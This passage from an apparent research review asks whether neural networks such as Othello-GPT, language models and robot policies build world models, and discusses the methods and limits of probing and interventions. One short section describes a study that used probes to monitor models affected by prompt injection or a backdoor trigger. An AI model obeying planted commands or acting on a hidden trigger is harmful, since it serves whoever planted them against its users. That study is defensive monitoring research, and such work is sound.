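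Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a flow chart of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. These neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but in most positions something else in the model kept the move available.

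Other findings also fit a patchwork. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal late in the game. Editing its internal board still changed its late-game moves, so it does not rely on the shortcut alone. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1 percent near the end, even though its top choice is nearly always legal. They also cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that the Othello-GPT trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on synthetic games does not have this problem.

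The evidence for local rules is good, but it does not rule out the board encoding. The decision trees take the state of the squares as input, and Singh and colleagues found that they work about as well when that input comes from probes of the network's own activations, so many of the later rules plausibly operate on an encoded board. It is also unclear what a less patchy method would look like in this network. An eight-layer transformer cannot replay the game one move at a time, as a person can, because that would take up to 60 sequential updates. It has to do much of the work in parallel, so even a tidy algorithm would look like a large number of local checks.

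The encoding itself is more orderly than the rules that produce it. Separate linear probes for three states of 64 squares give 192 directions, which might have nothing to do with each other. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested a probe that assumes a common structure:

score for "square s is in state c" = rₛᵀ B f_c

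Each square has its own list of numbers rₛ, and the three states (empty, mine and yours) have lists f_c that are the same for every square. The probe computes a matrix B from the activations, which records the state of each square. This probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The encoded board is therefore unlikely to be a collection of unrelated facts, but the network could still update it by either one general method or hundreds of special cases.

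In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine whose network receives the board as input. They found that in some positions the network encodes the best moves for later turns, and that its choice of move depends on this encoding. Of all the results from games, this comes closest to showing a predictive world model, because the Othello and Sudoku probes mostly read representations of the current position.

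### Legal moves are not instructions

Othello-GPT shows that a network can encode a situation that never appears in its input and use that encoding. But it has a single fixed task and receives no instructions, so nobody can ask it, for example, to take a corner. Because its training games consist of random moves, its best strategy is to spread its predictions evenly over all the legal moves.

In *MetaOthello*, one network learned games with different rules. The same opening moves could belong to more than one game, so the network had to infer which rules applied. Chawla and colleagues found a signal in the middle layers that identifies the game, and editing it changed which rules the network followed. This signal is slightly closer to an instruction, but it only determines which moves are legal, whereas "Put the red cup in the left drawer" picks out one cup and one drawer from everything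 the robot could move or open.

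## Do language models keep track of the situations that text describes?

Ordinary text changes a situation much as moves change a board. After "You pick up the key", the chest that held the key is empty, although the sentence doesn't mention the chest. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such changes in the activations of two early language models, BART and T5. One set of texts listed the contents of a row of beakers, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix the coloured liquids in them. The other set came from TextWorld, a text-based game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. The researchers trained the models to continue these texts, then trained linear probes to read the current state of each beaker or object. The table shows how often every fact was right:

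| Method | One beaker | All beakers | One game item | Whole game state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The beaker probes read the activations at the words that give a beaker's starting contents. Those activations can reflect later instructions because both models process the whole text at once before producing any output. The probes clearly recovered some information about the beakers' contents, but not reliably. For a single beaker, the T5 probe did only 13 points better than guessing that nothing had changed, and it got every beaker right in one text out of seven.

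Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations. They took two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction that emptied the first beaker and the other with an instruction that emptied the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first, to encode both beakers as empty, a situation neither text described. After the edit, the next instruction T5 generated was possible in that situation 75 percent of the time, up from 38 percent before it. For BART, the figure rose from 20 to 58 percent.

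### Reading the activations or reading the output

A year later, in *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) tested BART on the same kind of beaker text but looked only at its predictions. They wrote 100 test cases and worked out which of the candidate next sentences described something a person could do, which ruled out pouring from an empty beaker, for example. The sentence BART rated most probable was a possible one in 48 percent of cases, compared with about 46 percent for picking at random.

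A probe can detect a faint signal that the rest of the network doesn't use, but a model must both encode the state and use it to pass the next-sentence test. Toshniwal and colleagues acknowledge that a failure on that test does not show whether the model failed to encode the state or failed to use it. BART may often have failed to encode the state accurately, since the probe rarely got all the beakers right. The editing experiment shows that BART's output depends to some extent on its encoding, though the experiment used simple synthetic texts in which one instruction emptied one beaker.

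Toshniwal and colleagues then trained BART to write out the contents of the beakers as well as the next instruction. Its accuracy for single beakers rose to between 90 and 92 percent, and its top choice was a possible sentence in 70 to 74 percent of cases. The original failure therefore came from ordinary next-sentence training rather than from a limit of the network's size or design.

### The whole situation or the part that matters

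The disagreement may also come from what researchers choose to probe for. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, point out that many tasks do not require a full world state, meaning every fact about the situation. A state abstraction is a simplified description that treats two states as the same if they differ only in ways that don't matter for some purpose. They distinguish three levels, depending on when the abstraction may merge two states:

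- **Enough to predict:** every action brings the same reward in both states and leads to the same simplified next states with the same probabilities.
- **Enough to compare actions:** every action has the same long-term value in both states, assuming the best possible choices afterwards.
- **Enough to act:** the best next action is the same in both states.

The first kind of abstraction supports a predictive world model. The other two are goal-relevant abstractions, which keep what the agent needs for its current goal and may discard the rest.

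Li, Cao and Cheung designed a task to find out which kind language models keep. In it, a model rearranges objects in a row of containers. In their example, the agent stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter. Only the creature should remain in the basket, so the best next action is to pick up the letter. A full world state also includes the coat two containers to the right, which doesn't need to move.

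Llama 2 and Mistral completed 2 to 3 percent of these tasks when given examples in the prompt, and about 90 percent after further training. Li, Cao and Cheung trained nonlinear probes on the activations at the point where the model chooses its next action, and scored the probes from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect). Further training of the models raised the scores for the agent's location, the containers it still had to visit and the direction of the next object by about 40 to 70 points. The scores for the full layout of objects and the names of the containers rose by less than 5 points. When a variant of the task made a previously irrelevant fact matter to the goal, the trained models encoded that fact too.

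It is unsurprising that a probe can detect the next object, since the model is about to write it. The encoding of containers that the agent will visit several steps later is better evidence of a representation built around the goal. Li, Cao and Cheung did not edit the activations, so they cannot say whether the models use that representation.

They also offer another reading of the Othello results. A player who knows every legal move can work out most of the board, so a network needs to represent nearly the full board just to predict legal moves. Finding the board in Othello-GPT therefore doesn't show that networks tend to build complete models of a situation when the task requires less.

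Following an instruction does not seem to require a model of the whole situation. A goal-relevant abstraction for the red cup would include the cup, the left drawer and anything in the way, but not the spoons in the right drawer. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from agents that keep explicit notes. When the task is to find a household object and put it somewhere, the learned notes contain the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is carrying and the current phase of the task. Hiding groups of these notes from the agent lowered its success rate by up to 36 percentage points.

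However, which facts are relevant depends on whose goal is used. If the goal is only to get the red cup into the left drawer, the coffee in the cup is as irrelevant as the spoons. But if the person giving the instruction also wants the drawer to stay dry, the robot needs to keep track of the coffee. An abstraction that is detailed enough for the literal instruction can therefore omit facts that matter to the intent behind it.

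### Working out the situation when the question arrives

Discarding the rest of the situation would be risky if the next instruction might concern the spoons. Language models can often avoid this problem because the earlier text remains available. In the container task, probes recovered the full layout almost perfectly from the activations at the words that name the objects, and the layout was missing only from the place where the model chose its next action.

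*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeLlama-13B on texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects going in and out, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, linear probes could identify which of the objects in the text were in Box 1 with nearly 90 percent accuracy, where chance is about 50 percent. Probes for identifying each object's box were less than 30 percent accurate, where chance is about 12 percent. The model apparently collects the facts about one box when it has to complete a sentence about that box, rather than updating a record of all seven as it reads.

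The encoders in BART and T5 process text in both directions, so a later instruction can change the activations for a beaker. CodeLlama processes text only from left to right, so the activations at a word don't depend on the words after it. This difference may explain why earlier researchers found updated states at the start of the text.

Collecting facts late makes mistakes likely if the model combines them carelessly. Tang and colleagues found that when a text says to remove an object from a box, CodeLlama attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object's name, regardless of the box. This works as long as each object appears only once. They predicted that it would fail in three other situations and tested 300 texts of each kind. These are the rates at which the model wrongly left out the object:

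| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the only hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag from the activations brought the object back in about 60 to 75 percent of the failures of the first two kinds, which is strong evidence that the tag causes many of them. A kitchen assistant with the same flaw could lose track of a cup in the cupboard because someone took another cup off the table. A benchmark in which every object is unique would not have revealed the flaw, because the test for it needed two similar objects.

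### Accurate activations and wrong answers

A model can also encode a situation correctly and still describe it wrongly. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces probes that decode whole statements instead of single facts. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", simple probes first identify the names and jobs at individual words. The method then matches each person to a job using a "binding subspace", a set of directions in which the activations for "Greg" resemble those for "nurse" but not those for "physicist". The result is a statement such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Although trained on fixed-template texts, the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations with the same content.

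Feng and colleagues then tested three situations in which models' answers were unfaithful to the text. In the first, the input contained a planted command (a prompt injection). In the second, training had given the model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour (a backdoor). In the third, gender bias could lead a model to call Laura the nurse despite what the text says. In all three, the decoded statements remained true to the text.

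So a model can represent a situation accurately and still answer incorrectly, much as a robot policy can encode the object that an instruction names and still take a different one. The causes may differ. A biased answer suggests that the model failed to use what it had encoded. With a planted command, the model might use an accurate representation but obey the wrong person. Distinguishing these causes requires probing for which instruction the model will follow. The probes also cover only a fixed list of people and properties, in texts where nothing changes.

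Conversations are harder to follow because people imply things and correct each other. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models with yes-or-no questions on dialogues about objects and people. They altered the dialogues slightly in seven ways, such as swapping two objects or changing "and" to "or". Some alterations reversed the correct answer. A model received credit for "robust accuracy" only if it answered correctly for the original dialogue and every altered version.

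On the dialogues that the researchers altered by hand, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74 percent of the original questions and 72 percent of the altered ones correctly, but its robust accuracy was 49 percent, which tied for the best result. That is still about twice what random errors would produce, since a model that was right three-quarters of the time would then get all five versions right only 24 percent of the time. Llama's errors are therefore concentrated in certain dialogues, and it handles many others consistently.

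Some of the smaller models can hardly have been tracking the situation. When the researchers stopped the dialogues partway through and asked simple questions about who and what had come up, Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered 98 percent of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 6 percent of those whose answer was "yes". The larger Llama-3.1-8B got 85 percent right overall. All ten models were small or already dated when the study appeared, so it is more useful as a guide to testing for tracking than as evidence of what current systems can do.

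### A grid of arbitrary words

In all these texts, a model can rely partly on what words usually mean. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, removed that help by assigning unrelated words to the positions of a 4×4 or 5×5 grid. They generated text by a random walk, moving to a neighbouring position at each step and writing down its word. The model is given only the words, but consecutive words are always neighbours, so a long enough walk reveals the grid. The researchers also arranged 16 or 25 words in a line and generated text by listing random pairs of neighbours.

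They measured whether the activations came to reflect the grid in two ways, after averaging the activations for each word over a stretch of text. The first measure is the normalized Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average list of activations for word i, and ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between the lists for words i and j. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. E falls as the activations for neighbouring words become more similar relative to those for all pairs. The second measure, distance correlation, compares the distance between two words' activations with the number of steps between them on the grid. It approaches 1 if words that are far apart on the grid also have activations that are far apart. In four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo 2), both measures generally improved as the walk got longer, as an earlier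 study by Park and colleagues found. Some models lost the pattern later in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues then asked whether the models could use this structure. In the prefilled condition, the walk appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, the walk appeared in the user's message, which asked for the next word, and a few formatting markers came before the model's answer. Any neighbour of the last word counted as correct. The models were reliable in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, even though their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both and, if anything, slightly better in the instruction condition.

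In a second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The four open models did poorly on most versions. Their best results were about 40 percent, on the 4×4 grid with rules of one or two steps.

Even those scores may reflect little use of the grid. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk gives 33 percent. For the two-step rule, the 4×4 grid has only eight possible pairs, which use each of the 16 words once, and the prompt showed six of them. A model that ruled out every word in the examples and guessed among the three left would also be right a third of the time.

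Lepori and colleagues tested whether the rule was the problem by describing the grid directly, with a list of coordinates and words. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 percent on the 4×4 grid. They also found that activations for the words in the examples of the rule reflected the grid less well than activations for the same words during the walk, so the structure had not fully carried over to the examples, where the model needed it.

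### Inert and deployable representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable for a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. A representation is inert if a probe can decode it but the model does not use it in that context. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. These terms apply relative to a task, so a model's encoding of the grid could be deployable for continuing the walk but inert for applying the rule.

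They conclude that the representations in their experiments are largely inert. The evidence is indirect, because they did not edit the activations to see whether the answers changed. Success in the prefilled condition doesn't prove that a model uses the representations either, since it can continue a walk by copying a word that followed the current word earlier. But the control with the written description makes it unlikely that the failures came from a general inability to apply the rule.

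They also tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. These did much better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt described the grid outright, both Gemini models scored at or near 100 percent. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, both usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the marking was lenient and did not cover where they placed the words. Telling the models the size of the grid and the nature of the rule raised their scores, but not to 100 percent.

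Written reasoning did not consistently help. Limiting it lowered Gemini Pro's accuracy, but removing it sometimes raised Flash's considerably. All four models date from 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so these scores do not show what the best current systems can do.

A model can fail to use a representation under one prompt but use it under another. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, repeated the rule task but first showed the models up to 32 solved examples from other grids. Each example had its own walk and its own arrangement of words, so the models could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models that the researchers studied most closely, linear probes decoded the grid equally well with and without the examples, so the probes'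 accuracy did not reflect the improvement.

Probes trained on prompts with solved examples failed on prompts without them, which suggests that the examples did change which directions in the activations encoded the grid. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that encoded the grid. This did more damage than erasing the same number of random directions, and the difference was greater when the prompt included solved examples, so the models relied more on the grid when they had examples. They still relied on it only partly, and Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the examples also taught shortcuts, such as ruling out words that the prompt had already used.

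## What does a successful probe show, and what does it leave open?

In the Qwen3 models, linear probes decoded the grid equally well whether the prompts led to good or poor answers. A high probe score can therefore have very different explanations. The probe may have computed the target itself, or it may have decoded something that only correlates with the target. Even if the network does encode the target, the encoding may be a faint by-product of a rich network, and later layers may not use it. These objections are ordered from easiest to hardest to answer.

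### The probe may learn the task itself

As Andreas warned, a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this with a control task, in which the probe is trained to predict arbitrary labels.

Suppose a researcher has thousands of images from 50 kitchens and wants to know whether a robot policy's activations encode that a drawer is open. In most of the kitchens, the drawer is nearly always open or nearly always closed, so a probe could score well by identifying the kitchen and memorizing its drawer's usual state. To measure how much a probe can memorize, the researcher tosses a coin once for each kitchen and labels all of that kitchen's images with the result. A probe can predict these labels on new images only by identifying the kitchen and memorizing its label.

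Suppose a linear probe is right about the drawer 94 percent of the time and about the coin 60 percent, while a nonlinear probe scores 95 and 92 percent. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's two scores, which is 34 points for the linear probe and 3 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate about the drawer, but it could have got nearly the same score by memorization alone.

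Hewitt and Liang's experiments used ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes' task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

| Probe | Activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | First layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
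| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | First layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate, but it could memorize far more. The last two rows show that accuracy alone can also understate the difference between representations. ELMo's second layer scored hardly better than untrained layers, but its probe relied much less on recognizing individual words. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, whereas Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

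*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity, arguing that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control label is the same in every sentence, so the control task leaves out much of what makes the real task hard. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorized its answers.

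*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the selectivity measure gave the wrong result. A new kind of probe scored 74 percent on the control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described given the activations. The description has to include what the probe learned, so memorizing the labels makes it longer.

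Researchers still use control tasks, and the better controls target the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

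### The probe may read something that accompanies the target

High selectivity is weaker evidence that a network encodes a property than Barez and colleagues suggest, because the random labels used to measure it only control for memorizing. If drawers in the test images are open only when the robot's hand is near them, a highly selective probe for open drawers may be detecting the position of the hand.

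Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a problem of this kind in the language model Qwen3-14B. They gave it 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation), respectively. A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. But each type came from its own benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in vocabulary, style and number of answer options. When the researchers subtracted from the activations everything linearly predictable from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3.

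The procedure guaranteed this drop. Every deductive question came from one benchmark, and the other two types each came from their own, so removing the benchmark variable also removed the type of reasoning. Even a network that encoded reasoning type perfectly would have produced the same drop. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that the subtraction may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, without the benchmark variable, to future work.

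The paper's title therefore claims too much. The experiment leaves open whether Qwen3-14B encodes the type of reasoning, and it shows that the original score of 100 percent could not have answered that question. The same weakness affects any probing study that takes the examples for each category from a different source.

Fixing this takes better data rather than a better probe. The researcher needs images of open drawers with the hand near and far, in good light and bad. For instructions, the researcher can use counterfactual pairs, which keep the scene the same and change the instruction. Where such data are unavailable, a baseline can at least measure how well a probe could do without detecting the target. Some research on conflicting instructions uses a baseline of this kind, which predicts the label from surface metadata alone.

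### A rich enough network makes almost anything readable

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that even a probe that passes these tests and reads the state of the drawer may reveal little about how the network organizes its information. For example, an untrained program could compute thousands of random curved functions of a camera image. A weighted sum of enough of these functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity that depends on the image, including how far the drawer is open.

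Their proposition makes this precise. Let f(x) be the list of random features computed from an image x, and let z(x) be the true values of the factors of interest. If the features are of a kind rich enough to express those factors, then for any tolerated error ε, a long enough list will almost certainly allow some grid of weights W with

average of ‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

The proposition guarantees that suitable weights exist, though not that a probe with a limited number of training images will find them.

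A good linear readout is thus compatible with two very different networks. In one, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the factors account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, the factors are readable but most of the variation is unrelated to them. The researchers propose three diagnostics to tell the two apart.

The first, reverse predictivity, turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the factors. It uses R², the share of variance that a prediction accounts for:

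reverse R² = variance due to the factors / total variance of the activations

Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 1 from how far the drawer is open and 9 from unrelated structure. If the unrelated structure lies in other directions, a linear probe can ignore it and perfectly predict how far the drawer is open, so the forward R² is 1. The reverse R² is only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

The drawer's 0.1 needs to be compared with the largest share of the variance that a single factor could account for, which is the share along the direction in which the activations vary most. If the unrelated variance is spread evenly over nine directions, every direction has a variance of 1, so the maximum is 0.1 and the drawer accounts for as much as any single factor could. If all the unrelated variance lies along one direction, the maximum is 0.9, and the drawer accounts for only a ninth of that.

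Spectral concentration tests whether the directions with the most variance also follow the factors. The researcher takes as many of these leading directions as there are factors, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each one's variance that the factors predict. If all the unrelated variance lay along one direction, the drawer would score 0. For the remaining diagnostic, transfer to new conditions, the researcher trains a probe on images in one visual style and tests it on images in another.

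Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on a simulation with two hidden factors, then on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. For DINOv3, the factors were the positions of people and animals in 10,000 computer-drawn scenes in each of two styles.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Simulation, trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
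| Simulation, trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DINOv3, random weights | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.88 | 0.18 |

In the simulation, a forward probe cannot distinguish an untrained network from a trained one, as the proposition predicts. Reading a faint signal takes large weights, so the penalty on them pushes the network to encode the factors more strongly.

The random-features argument is weaker for DINOv3. The untrained version reached only 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe, which left room for training to make a difference, as with Othello-GPT. In one of the two styles, the trained DINOv3 reached about 35 percent of its ceiling, compared with 5 percent for the untrained version. Its probes also transferred fairly well. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, compared with a fall from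 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained version. Kutluozen and colleagues place DINOv3 somewhere between the two kinds of network. However, although positions were easier to read from larger versions of DINOv3, they accounted for a smaller share of those versions' variance. On two standard image benchmarks, the factors could be decoded better from the trained network than from the untrained one, but the trained network had a lower reverse R².

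Kutluozen and colleagues stress that high scores on the diagnostics are necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen factors. Low scores rule out such a model, but they do not rule out other kinds of encoding. A network can still encode a factor faithfully along a curve, or in directions with little variance.

A linear world model is also a stricter standard than the question of instruction-following requires. A robot's network has to encode the table, the light and its own arm as well as the drawer, so the drawer's state could account for a hundredth of the variance in its activations and still determine whether the arm reaches for the handle. Transfer is the most relevant of the three diagnostics, because a robot that works in one kitchen may have to work in another.

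### The network may not use what the probe reads

Even a perfect probe may read information that has no effect on the network's output. Li and colleagues, who proposed formal criteria for world models, consider this a practical danger because, with enough activations, a linear readout will probably find some simple fact that the network never uses.

Interventions can rule this out if the behaviour changes in a specific way, since almost any large disturbance will change what a network does. Sahoo and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by pushing Qwen3-14B's activations from one type of reasoning towards another. This corrected 40 percent of the answers, but pushes of the same size in random directions corrected 32 percent on average, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one. Without this comparison, the 40 percent would have looked like a success.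 However, the test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

They also added two directions at once. The model's output became incoherent every time, whether the directions were targeted or random, so the size of the edit was enough to cause the incoherence. Edits this large can push activations outside the range that real inputs produce, where the network may behave very differently from how it normally works.

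Tests can't stay entirely within the normal range either, because with ordinary inputs the encoding of the drawer always appears together with everything else that goes with an open drawer. Only an unusual combination can show which of them matters. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing causality on activations that no real input would produce. The best safeguard is to predict an effect too specific for mere damage to cause. The Othello edits produced such an effect, since the network's moves became legal on the edited board even when no game could have led to that board.

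Edits that only make performance worse are weaker evidence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved two language models' activations for a city away from its true latitude and longitude. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer to the true coordinates improved the answers only slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the models were already close to their best. This is plausible, but damage to the activations could also explain the large drop in performance.

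### Is the argument from interventions circular?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues argue that requiring an agent's behaviour to change consistently after an edit, as if the world itself had changed, amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have a causal world model, so using this consistency to prove that there is a world model risks assuming the conclusion. Richens and colleagues add that when a researcher trains a probe on known answers, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

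The charge is unfair because researchers measure the consistency in an experiment rather than simply assume it. The experiment can fail to find it, as when an attempt to steer Qwen3-14B did no better than random edits. The earlier theorem is also about changes in the environment, such as a new latch on the drawer, whereas an edit changes only the agent's activations. If a robot reaches for the handle after an edit to its encoding of the drawer, its behaviour depends on that encoding. This is a much weaker conclusion than competence across many changed environments, and it doesn't require assuming such competence. The theorem of Richens and colleagues itself relies on consistent behaviour to establish a world model, and researchers would have to check for that behaviour in any real agent too.

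The analysis can still be circular. Researchers choose which layer to edit, in which direction and how strongly. If they adjust these choices until the behaviour changes, and explain every failure as an edit that missed the encoding, no result could count against the claim that the network has a world model. They can avoid this by making the choices on one set of inputs and testing them on another. As for whether the world model is in the network or the probe, a probe may supply the direction of an edit, but the network alone computes the behaviour that follows.

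### Formal criteria

Li and colleagues turn these concerns into a definition. Let w be the full state of the world, x what the network observes of it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns x into activations. The activations contain a world model if

g(f₁(x)) = m(w)

Here m(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as "the left drawer is open", and g is a readout such as a linear probe. Both m and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, because otherwise any network would qualify. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately.

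Several further conditions exclude trivial cases and capture use:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple readout can get the description straight from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map in a language model does not prove that the network computed it.
- It is *emergent* if no simple readout can get the description from the output. When a network's task is to report whether the drawer is open, it is no surprise to find that information one layer earlier.
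- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, such as whether the arm reaches for the handle. The computation then factors through the representation, meaning that one can predict this aspect from the description alone, without the rest of the activations.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have no other kind.

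The first two conditions concern how surprising a finding is. A robot's encoding of the cup it is about to grasp may fail the "emergent" condition, because the cup can be inferred from the movement, and still be what guides the hand. The causal condition matters more for following instructions, but its equation could hold on ordinary inputs through correlation alone, so testing it properly requires editing the encoding.

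By these criteria, according to Li and colleagues, a lookup table that perfectly predicts a game of noughts and crosses has no useful "model" of the game, whereas under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a large enough table does contain one. Li and colleagues ask how a system works because two systems with the same score may generalize very differently.

### When does a correspondence count as a representation?

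Philosophers have also asked what makes a brain state represent one thing and not another. One answer is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In rats, for example, brain cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together.

Such correspondences are easy to find because, with enough freedom in choosing the relations, one can match almost any two sets of the same size. Nicholas Shea concludes in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that a correspondence helps determine what a state represents only if the system uses it. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, adds that the system must contain an operation that works on the relations themselves. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares activations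 at different words, is one candidate for such an operation.

Williams divides use into two requirements. *Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the internal relations. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of this in language models. They extracted the change that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model and added it to the activations for other countries. This often moved the model towards the right capital, but had no effect in 37 percent of cases. *Success relevance* means that the system performs better the more closely its internal structure matches what it supposedly represents. The relations among a frog's brain states might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but a closer match would not help the frog catch flies.

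Success relevance is hard to establish for language models because the statistics of text also reflect facts about the world. A map of capitals inside a model might correspond to geography, or just to which names tend to appear together. Williams proposes testing cases where the two differ. For instance, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. A researcher could edit the model's activations to fit either the facts or the word statistics better, and see which edit improves performance more.

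What counts as better performance depends on the system's task, which Williams infers from its training. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when its next word is probable. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, "Warsaw" would remain a successful prediction until people's writing reflected the change. Further training on human ratings can reward answers for being true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is more sceptical, and argues that this further training only changes what the representations are about, from word statistics to human beliefs.

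The same reasoning applies to a robot policy that learns by copying demonstrations. Its training corrects any departure from the demonstrators' movements, whether or not the cup ends up in the drawer. On Williams's account, its internal states might therefore represent the demonstrators' habits, and checking this would require testing the policy in kitchens where those habits fail.

### What each kind of evidence licenses one to say

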